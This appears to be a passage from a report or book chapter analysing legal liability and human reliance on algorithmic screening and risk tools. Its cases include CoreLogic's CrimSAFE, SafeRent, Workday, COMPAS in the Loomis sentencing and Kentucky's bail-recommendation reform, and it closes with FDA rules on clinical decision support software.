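### CoreLogic and the message to "verify"

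The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22. Applicants there usually rely on discrimination laws, which let them challenge a practice for its disparate impact, meaning that it harms one racial or other protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it to. When a vendor replies that the customer makes the decision, the dispute is then about who caused the harm.

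Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut apartment building managed by WinnResidential. In April 2016 she applied to move into a larger apartment so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. WinnResidential checked him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records from more than 800 jurisdictions. The report read "Record(s) Found", and the leasing agent told Arroyo that the application had failed. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recounts these events in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

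The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo didn't learn this until December, when WinnResidential told her. CoreLogic had refused to give her Mikhail's file, first because she had no power of attorney, which his injury left him unable to grant, and then because her copy of a court certificate didn't show a seal. In April 2017 she found out that the charge had been dropped. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, almost 14 months after refusing him.

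Landlords control most of CrimSAFE's settings and choose which types of offence count, how serious they must be and how old they may be. They can look back up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. By default every user sees the full record. WinnResidential had hidden it from staff in its buildings, because it feared that leasing commissions would influence them, and let only senior managers see the details.

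CrimSAFE's report also included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant". The leasing agent could not see any records and so could not do this. Managers could have done it, but when Arroyo filed a discrimination complaint, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the finding and said it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

The trial judge held in 2023 that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, because the landlord makes the decision. The US Department of Justice backed Arroyo on appeal in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which urged the court to send the case back. In February 2026 the appeals court agreed with Arroyo in part. It held that the act excludes no type of company, and that a company can be liable without making the final decision.

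CoreLogic still won, because Arroyo had to show a direct connection between CoreLogic's conduct and the refusal. The court looks for harm at the first step after the defendant's act. Here the landlord made its own choices between CoreLogic's act and the harm, including which settings to use, who could see the record, whether to investigate and whether to refuse.

Arroyo's lawyers tried to hold CoreLogic responsible for WinnResidential's decision using the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which a company can be liable if a biased supervisor gives a manager false complaints and the manager fires the employee because of them. The judges replied that the theory applies only where the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else's bias. CoreLogic had supplied accurate records that matched WinnResidential's criteria, and had disclaimed any suggestion that the records dictated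 a particular result.

The court was right that CoreLogic never decided to exclude people with pending shoplifting charges. It was less convincing when it counted the message's instruction to verify in CoreLogic's favour, because nobody followed the instruction and the software delivered it to an employee who had neither the information nor the authority to follow it. WinnResidential deserves more of the blame, since it hid the records. But CoreLogic designed the setting that allowed the instruction to appear without the records, and it could have sent such reports only to people able to open them.

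Arroyo settled with WinnResidential, so no court decided whether it had broken the law. The appeals court also reversed a small award against CoreLogic over how it handled her request for the file.

### What SafeRent had to remove from its product

CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions had become SafeRent Solutions by the time of the next lawsuit, as Cohen Milstein (2024), a law firm for the tenants, explains. The lawsuit concerned the SafeRent Score. According to the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024), a landlord set a minimum score, the software compared the applicant's score with it, and the report could then recommend "decline" or "accept with conditions".

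Black and Hispanic tenants sued in Massachusetts over low SafeRent scores for people who pay with housing vouchers, a public subsidy that covers most of the rent. They alleged that the score ignored the voucher. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2022), landlords could not adjust the score or add weight for a voucher, and did not know how SafeRent weighted the data.

If a public agency's voucher covers $1,400 of a tenant's $1,800 monthly rent, her old credit-card debt is some evidence of whether she will pay the other $400, but very little evidence of whether the $1,400 will be paid. A landlord who sees both the debt and the voucher can quickly work this out, but one who sees only a score of 440 and a minimum of 500 cannot.

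SafeRent asked the judge to dismiss the case because it did not make the final decision on any tenant. According to Fortune (2024), the tenants' lawyers and the Department of Justice answered that SafeRent's algorithm still affected who got housing, and the judge let those claims proceed. SafeRent then settled for $2.275 million, of which up to $1.175 million was for tenants, and the judge gave final approval in November 2024. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether the score discriminated.

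The settlement changed the product for at least five years. SafeRent may not use its score to recommend approving or declining a voucher holder unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Without that validation, landlords receive only background information on voucher holders. A landlord who requests a score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently receive a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

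This goes further than telling landlords not to rely on the score alone, because a landlord can't defer to a recommendation that never appears. The certificate is the weak point, because SafeRent may not know who has a voucher. A landlord can make a false statement to get a score, though that would leave a record.

The two cases don't prove that a scoring vendor is liable and a filtering vendor is not. The CoreLogic judges had a full trial record, whereas the Massachusetts judge was only deciding whether the tenants' allegations justified a trial. SafeRent could have argued under the Second Circuit's test that landlords set the minimum score and made the final decision. The tenants would have had a better answer than Arroyo did, since a landlord who can't see or change the formula is much closer to being a conduit for it.

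### Showing a verdict or showing the records

A leasing agent who sees only "decline" has no reason to give the applicant and nothing to check. If the report also showed a pending shoplifting charge, with a date and a court, the agent could ask about it, as someone could have done in Mikhail's case by calling the court in Pennsylvania.

Changing the wording alone would have achieved little, because an agent who cannot see the record learns the same thing from "Record(s) Found" as from "decline". The agent treated "Record(s) Found" as a refusal even though it is the milder phrase and came with an instruction to verify.

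Showing full records to all staff has drawbacks too. WinnResidential's worry about commissions was reasonable, because an agent who earns money on each lease may overlook a serious record. Agents may also excuse a charge for an applicant they like and hold the same charge against another. A fixed rule at least treats both applicants alike and means fewer employees read about people's past offences.

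A landlord could keep most of the benefit by showing the leasing agent "manager review needed" and the manager the record. CrimSAFE can already produce a draft refusal letter, so the software could hold the letter until a manager has opened the record and entered a reason. If a landlord receives 2,000 applications a year, CrimSAFE flags one in ten, and each review takes 20 minutes, managers would spend about 67 hours a year on reviews. A manager in a hurry could still open the record and refuse without reading it, but she would have the information the leasing agent lacked.

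### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour, and that another job he applied for had requirements matching the work he was already doing on contract for the same company. These allegations appear in the 2024 opinion in *Mobley v. Workday* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

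Federal laws against employment discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that when an employer hands over a traditional part of its job, such as rejecting candidates, to another party, that party becomes its agent and can itself be liable. She rejected Mobley's separate claim that Workday is an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds workers for employers.

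Workday's software could make the company the employer's agent only if the software did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way". Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Workday's website supported his allegation by advertising "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process".

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this, and Workday's lawyer accepted that they would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor couldn't be liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be. The European judges saw a similar gap between SCHUFA and the bank. In both cases, the company that understands the formula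 says it doesn't make the decision, and its customer decides without understanding the formula.

Lin also drew on an older case about a pension administrator whose calculations gave men higher payments than women. The administrator was liable as the employer's agent. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

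Workday countered that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and doesn't allow lawsuits against the agents themselves. It relied on an earlier appeals ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late, and that the argument was wrong in any case because a supervisor works under the employer's close control and has limited means, and neither is true of Workday.

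The 2024 ruling took Mobley's allegations as true, and he still has to prove them. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no human read the application, but it doesn't show whose rule the software applied. The employer might have set the software to reject anyone who answered no to a question about a required licence. Only the settings and logs for that vacancy could show whether the rule was the employer's.

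A tool can also determine who gets considered for a job without rejecting anyone. For example, a recruiter who has four hours to review 300 applications, at six minutes each, can read only 40. If software ranks all 300 and she starts at the top, the other 260 applicants are not considered because of their rank, but the vendor can truthfully say that its tool rejected none of them and that the recruiter was free to read any application. If she reads in order of arrival, the ranking has no effect.

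### The dispute over a group lawsuit

Lin has dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally, and the case now concerns disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, which could cover millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and cited two appeals courts that agree.

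In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed as well. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. She held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A vendor therefore can't defend itself under that law just by showing that the employer did nothing unlawful.

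In September, the applicants asked for permission to sue on behalf of a much larger class. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The dispute covers three features. One compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advert, and Workday says most customers have never used it. Another rates how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest.

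Workday argues that each customer sets up the platform differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that these features assessed most of the applications. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants reply that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once whether that logic disadvantages a protected group.

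Both arguments have some force. If a tool gives older applicants lower ratings, a court could measure that across all customers. Whether anyone missed out on an interview because of the ratings depends on how each recruiter used them, as with the ranking of 300 people. A court could partly address this by limiting the group to employers that had switched a feature on, but it would still have to decide how much proof of reliance to require from each of them.

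If Lin breaks up the age group, its members may bring individual cases, but the applicants say that cost and complexity make this unrealistic, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. Federal agencies are unlikely to step in for them, because President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against the use of disparate impact claims. Lin has not yet ruled on the age group and plans to hear arguments on the larger class in March 2027.

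### Filiquarian and the disclaimer that its advertising contradicted

Some vendors try to avoid being covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act by telling customers not to use a product for hiring or lending. Filiquarian Publishing sold 99-cent phone apps that searched criminal records in a particular state or county. Its disclaimers denied that it was a consumer reporting agency, a company that supplies information about people for decisions such as hiring, credit or housing. Under the Act, these agencies must, among other duties, take reasonable steps to make their reports accurate.

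Filiquarian's advertising contradicted its disclaimer. The company asked one app's customers whether they were hiring somebody and wanted to find out quickly if that person had a record, according to American Banker's *Marketers of Criminal Background Reports Settle FCRA Case*. The FTC (2013) alleged that Filiquarian expressly told buyers of each app that they could use the reports for employment purposes. The FTC treated the company as a consumer reporting agency because of what it sold and how it advertised it. In *Background screening reports and the FCRA* (2013), the FTC warned other companies that a disclaimer wouldn't change their status either.

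Filiquarian settled and agreed not to violate the act in future, so no judge ruled on the FTC's reasoning. That reasoning is hard to fault, because if a disclaimer were enough, any company could sell background checks to employers and avoid the act's duties by adding one sentence to its terms. The same reasoning would apply to a model developer that advertised its chatbot for screening tenants while its terms, like OpenAI's consumer terms, forbade using outputs for credit, housing or employment decisions.

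Advertising can undermine a sole-basis clause too. A vendor that promises employers faster hiring will struggle to argue later that it expected recruiters to open every application.

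## Risk scores for judges, police and caseworkers

Judges and other officials usually work with a risk score that a state or agency has picked for them, whereas landlords and employers choose which score to buy. The rules for officials usually let them disagree with the score. Wisconsin's highest court requires a judge who considers one to explain what else supports the sentence. Kentucky's legislature instead attached a recommendation to the score and required a reason only from judges who departed from it.

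Kentucky's courts also kept records of more than 100,000 bail decisions from just before and after that change, so researchers can estimate how much a recommendation influenced judges' decisions. They could not do this from a handful of lawsuits.

### What COMPAS was designed for

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a risk assessment tool from Northpointe, a company that later became part of equivant. Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted it statewide in 2012. The software uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. A separate part of its report covers needs such as housing, work and addiction treatment.

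Like nH Predict's estimates for patients, COMPAS scores describe groups, and Northpointe's guide for practitioners warned that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". For example, Wisconsin's corrections department said that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early in life and has failed on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence.

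Both organisations therefore expected staff to disagree with the tool. Northpointe's guide said agencies should encourage staff to "override the computed risk as appropriate", and the department's manual predicted that they would do so in about 10% of cases. Giving an expected rate is more useful than a bare warning, because a caseworker who overrides one score in ten knows her employer expects it. But a supervisor could treat the figure as a quota, as naviHealth's managers reportedly did with predicted lengths of stay.

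### How a judge used Eric Loomis's scores

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The court-ordered presentence report included his COMPAS risk scores, which were high on all three scales. It also said that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

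The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, that a sentence based on group data was not an individual one, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, pointed out that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would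 have imposed the same sentence without them.

### Why the court allowed the score

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence, with no justice dissenting. On accuracy, it reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, though not how the software weighted them, and could use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. On individual sentencing, it agreed that using the score as the determinative factor would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that a score weighed alongside other evidence gave the judge more complete information. It accepted the tool's use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

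The court then barred judges from using COMPAS to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed".

These limits are hard to reconcile with the uses the court approved. A judge may consider a low score when diverting someone to an alternative to prison, and any score when assessing whether supervision in the community would be safe. But for many defendants the choice is between prison and supervision in the community. If a judge uses a low score to keep one of two similar defendants out of prison, the other goes to prison partly because his score was high, which arguably breaks the court's prohibition.

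The requirement of independent support is better, because judges must give reasons whether or not they agree with the score. But the other factors may not be independent of the score. COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history. Loomis's report recorded 12 arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The judge cited Loomis's history and record on supervision as independent reasons, then cited a score calculated from much the same facts. This counted the same evidence twice, as the St. Louis detectives did when they built a line-up around a face match.

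The claim that the score did not change the outcome rests on the judge's word. A judge defending his sentence has an obvious reason to say that a disputed score made no difference, and no one can rerun the hearing without it. Still, his claim is plausible given that record, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, meaning depend on it. Every sole-basis clause needs this distinction, but it is hard to verify because a transcript would look much the same whether the judge had considered the score or relied on it.

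Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She thought her own court didn't understand the tool. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court still refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

### Five warnings that nobody seems to have tested

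Any sentencing report in Wisconsin that contains COMPAS scores must now list the court's limits on their use and five cautions. Three of the cautions are that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify groups and not particular individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The other two are that nobody had yet checked the scores against a Wisconsin population and that Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing. The court expected others to update the list as new research came out.

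The research available in 2016 was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found "no sound evidence" that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. A second California study, from 2010, found that the general reoffending scale met the usual standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed data from Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, a conclusion Northpointe disputed. Another study, cited by Abrahamson, found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

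Given these results, a judge who followed COMPAS in nearly every case would struggle to justify doing so by the tool's accuracy alone. She might still argue that she had no better basis for her decisions, since the court complained that judges and corrections officers had often relied on intuition.

The vendor, equivant, presented the ruling more favorably in its summary, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*. Under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", it wrote that the state could continue to use the product "to aid judges with sentencing decisions". In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could obey the warnings. He said that a high score will, all else being equal, make a minimum sentence or a sentence without prison much less likely.

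No published study appears to have measured whether the five warnings changed any sentences. The Loomis case can't answer this, because the judge had seen the limits stated in Loomis's report but not the warnings, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence anyway. A researcher could compare the sentences of people with similar criminal records but different COMPAS scores, before and after July 2016. If the warnings work, the gap between those sentences should have shrunk. Without such a study, the warnings are evidence only of what the court wanted from judges, and the best evidence on how judges use scores comes from elsewhere.

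### How Kentucky attached a default to its score

Kentucky has used a formula since 1976 to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the period that researchers have studied most closely, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant in jail and added up points for factors such as earlier failures to appear, pending cases and the seriousness of the charge. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the booking, the officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the number of points. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

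House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate predictions from recommendations, which tools usually deliver together. A prediction estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, while a recommendation is advice on what the judge should do and so includes somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's cut-off covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. The legislature could have used the same score to match judges'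 existing practice by setting the cut-off below 4 points instead of below 14.

The lender's income tool also gives both an estimate, "$4,100", and a recommendation, "decline". The recommendation depends on a threshold that someone chose, and the underwriter may never learn who chose it.

### How much the recommendation moved judges

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. She excluded minor offences for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of cases would have changed as those offences disappeared from the jails.

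She first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, for which the law introduced a recommendation, with high-risk cases, for which it didn't. Before the law, judges released about 31% of the first group without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, or by about half. Release rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before June 2011, which makes it more likely that the law caused the difference, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

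Her second method looks only at defendants near the cutoff. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the defendant with 13 gets the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants with 13 points without money bail. Part of that gap came from other differences, because defendants with 14 points also carried the label "high" and more often had an earlier felony conviction. Those differences had already produced a gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law, which leaves 6.2 attributable to the recommendation. Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40% over that rate.

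Before June 2011 officers and judges didn't have to discuss the risk level, so the law may have given some judges a prediction as well as a recommendation. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. Both groups received the same recommendation, so any jump in judges' decisions at that line should come from the label. The jump was 9.9 points after the law and about four-fifths as large before it, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she put the effect of the recommendation at 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

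A one-point difference on a 24-point scale is very little evidence about a defendant, yet when it changed his label from "moderate" to "low", judges treated him noticeably better, as the 9.9 points show. They knew his label but not his score, so they couldn't tell how close he was to the cutoff. They could have learned this from his score, but not from a warning like Wisconsin's that scores are imprecise.

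### Fear of blame

Suppose a judge releases a man without bail, and he robs a shop the following week. Her decision looks like a mistake, which could hurt her in Kentucky, where voters elect judges. If she had set bail at $5,000 and he had stayed in jail because he couldn't pay, nobody would know whether he would have robbed the shop. An underwriter is in a similar position, since a lender's accounts show defaulted loans but not the good borrowers it turned away.

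Albright turns this into a simple model. A judge requires money bail when

*p*ₘ × *c*ₘ > *p*𝒹 × *c*𝒹

where *p*ₘ is the chance of misconduct if she releases the defendant without bail, *c*ₘ is the blame she would then face, *p*𝒹 is the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and *c*𝒹 is what detaining him costs her. Say that *p*ₘ is 0.15 and *c*ₘ is 10, so the left side is 1.5. If *p*𝒹 is 0.5 and *c*𝒹 is 2, the right side is 1, and she requires money. Now the legislature recommends release. If he offends, she can say that she followed the law, and the blame falls from 10 to 6. The left side becomes 0.9 and she lets him go, although her view of the risk hasn't changed at all.

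Albright found that Kentucky's new law affected judges who already knew the risk level, across the whole range of scores from 0 to 13 points. This suggests that the recommendation did more than give judges information about risk. Releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Their low risk was obvious, so the label could have added little to what judges knew.

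The same pressure could work against defendants. A judge who releases someone despite a recommendation to detain takes more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Kentucky never issued recommendations to detain, so the study can't measure this effect, but Albright offers some anecdotes. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist whose comments concerned software that flags high-risk patients asked how anyone could "just" let a flagged patient go.

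### Accuracy, time and effort as rival explanations

A high rate of agreement with the tool may only mean that the tool is usually right, as with the underwriters' low override rates. People may also agree because they lack time, fear blame, or have to follow a procedure that makes disagreeing more work. These explanations call for different remedies.

Greater accuracy can't explain what happened in Kentucky in June 2011, because the formula was the same in July as in May. A 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright describes, found a similar effect with sentencing guidelines, the tables that turn an offence and a criminal record into a recommended sentence. In some cases someone had miscalculated the recommendation, and the mistake changed the sentence. Those judges were certainly not following the recommendation because it was right. They may have trusted the worksheet because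 it was usually right, which is reasonable but lets errors through when nobody checks for them.

Lack of time probably matters in every bail system, since a judge who has a few minutes on the telephone will look for a short summary. But the calls in Kentucky were just as short before the law, so time pressure alone can't explain the jump, though it could have made it bigger. To find out, a researcher could compare judges' decisions on nights with many bookings and nights with few. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a study of how US judges use these tools, covers both short hearings and judges' concern for their reputations, which may be hard to separate in a real courtroom.

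Effort is the alternative explanation that Albright's study addresses least well. From the same day in June 2011, judges had to give a reason for setting money bail for a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant, but not for following the recommendation. Giving a two-word reason takes almost no effort, so fear of blame seems the more likely cause. Yet small obstacles can matter when someone makes the same decision many times a week, and having to say "flight risk" aloud about a woman with a job and no record might make a judge think again. That would also fit the result for people with no risk factors, where judges had little misconduct to fear and may have asked for money mainly out of habit.

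Comparing judges could help to separate the effect of blame from the effect of effort. If blame is the cause, judges who face a contested election should respond differently from those who run unopposed, while the effort of giving a reason is the same for both. Kentucky could also have required judges to give a reason whether or not they followed the risk score, as Wisconsin does. If releases had then risen by much less than 15 points, the unequal effort would explain much of the actual increase.

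Little evidence supports any explanation in the case of Loomis's judge. He read a long record of arrests and failed supervision, and a score calculated largely from that record was consistent with his view. He may not have deferred to the score at all. But it did give him something to cite for a harsh decision, and if Albright is right, that is useful even to a judge who has already made up his mind.

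### The effect faded

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) followed Kentucky for longer and were less impressed by the reform. They found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released from jail rose by only 4 percentage points, compared with the 37 expected if judges had always followed the recommendation. Albright's 15 points is consistent with this because she counted bail decisions, not releases. Some defendants can afford money bail and would go home with or without the requirement.

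The recommendation changed many decisions, but judges still rejected it in roughly half of the cases where it applied. Looking at only one of these results would overstate either judges' deference to the tool or their disregard for it.

According to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's estimates cover roughly the first two years, because her data stop in June 2013, when the version of the score she studied went out of use.

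Nobody has shown why the effect faded. The law may have offered less protection from blame as it became familiar. Albright cites research in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, and a few such cases over five years could make judges feel much less protected. Disagreeing may also have taken less effort once every judge had a stock phrase ready. The change of tool in 2013 could also have contributed.

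The effect of a safeguard or a default can fade, so the result of an evaluation depends on when it is done. An evaluation in late 2011 would have found a large effect, and one in 2016 a much smaller one. Vendors tend to measure a new design in a pilot, when staff are paying attention to it.

### Immigration officers and a recommendation that disappeared

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants, made roughly the opposite change to Kentucky's. ICE officers had a tool that could recommend releasing a detained person, and the agency later removed that recommendation. Release rates fell by 50%, according to a 2024 paper by Hausman that Albright describes.

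Fear of blame would predict this fall in releases. An officer who releases someone on the tool's recommendation can cite it if that person disappears, but without the recommendation the officer alone is responsible for the decision. However, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so some of the fall may have come from officers seeing higher risk scores. Officers may also have taken the removal of "release" from the available recommendations as a sign that the agency wanted fewer releases, even if the rules still allowed them.

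Outcomes could change this much without ICE's rules forbidding anything. A sole-basis clause would not have affected the change, because an officer who reads the whole file before detaining someone complies with the clause regardless of which recommendations the software can display.

### When officials override unevenly

Disagreement between officials and an AI tool can mean that the outcome depends on which official gets the case, though most rules on AI outputs treat it as a good sign. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the recommendations often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to factors such as criminal history and the grade of the charge. Both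 factors are reasonable to consider, but the tool probably already included them, so a judge who gives them extra weight may be counting them twice.

In Kentucky, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Before the law took effect, judges released about 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The rates then differed by about 10 points, even though the same recommendation applied to both groups.

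Most of the racial gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of either race, and not because individual judges followed it for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

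For example, suppose one judge sits in a rural county where 50 of 1,000 defendants are Black, and another in a city where 350 of 1,000 are. Before the law took effect, both released 30% of defendants without money bail. Afterwards the rural judge releases 50% and the city judge 35%, and each releases Black and white defendants at the same rate. Overall, 44% of white defendants but only 37% of Black defendants are now released without money bail, a gap that auditing each judge separately would miss.

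Why the judges responded differently is unclear. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give a judge less political cover in a more racially mixed county. She collected data on judges' experience, elections and local crime to test other explanations, and the pattern mostly held. But it lost statistical significance when she accounted for whether a county was rural, so the effects of a county's racial mix and of its being rural or urban are hard to separate in her data.

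Giving judges less discretion could narrow the racial gap, but it could also remove a check on bias in the score itself. If every judge had followed the recommendation exactly, the overall gap between white and Black defendants would have been 3.3 points instead of 9.3. Another study, cited by Albright, estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% with no increase in crime. But the remaining 3.3 points come from the score, which rates Black defendants higher on average because they have more recorded convictions and failures to appear. If some of those records reflect heavier policing, following the score consistently would pass that bias on to everyone it affects, and no judge would be in a position to notice.

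Kentucky's rule also made uneven overrides hard to examine, because judges could give "flight risk" as a reason, which offers a reviewer almost no information. A court could ask for the specific fact behind it, such as a missed hearing in March, and record whether the score had already counted that fact. It could then compare override rates by judge, county and race for people with the same number of points. The county comparison would have revealed Kentucky's gap, but someone with authority over more than one court has to review it.

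## Medical software that a clinician must be able to check

Wisconsin's judges receive a COMPAS score without learning how the software weighted the answers behind it. In medicine, US law gives developers a reason to disclose more. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which makes it subject to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device. The exclusion applies only if, among other conditions, the developer intends clinicians to be able to check the basis for each recommendation.

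The exemption is valuable because a device may need FDA clearance or approval before it is sold. In effect, the clinician's review replaces the FDA's, so the exemption protects patients only if the clinician actually carries out that review.

### The four conditions

Software must meet all four of these conditions, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a signal or pattern from a sensor such as a heart monitor.
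2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and does not intend her to "rely primarily" on any of them when deciding about a patient.

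The words "rely primarily" set a stricter standard than a sole-basis clause. A doctor who accepts the software's choice of drug after only a glance at the patient's age has relied on the software primarily, though not solely. But the test depends on what the developer intends, not on what the doctor does, whereas the European judges in the SCHUFA case looked at how lenders used the score.

### What a developer should disclose

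The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a developer may find another way to make review possible. The FDA recommends naming the professionals and patients the software is for, and stating what data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be. The developer should also describe in plain language how it built the algorithm, which data it used and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the results apply to her patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

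Two of the FDA's examples show that these disclosures can determine whether software counts as a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other depression treatments, both using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program does not supply the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device. Its developer could make it exempt by adding the missing information, without changing how it ranks treatments.

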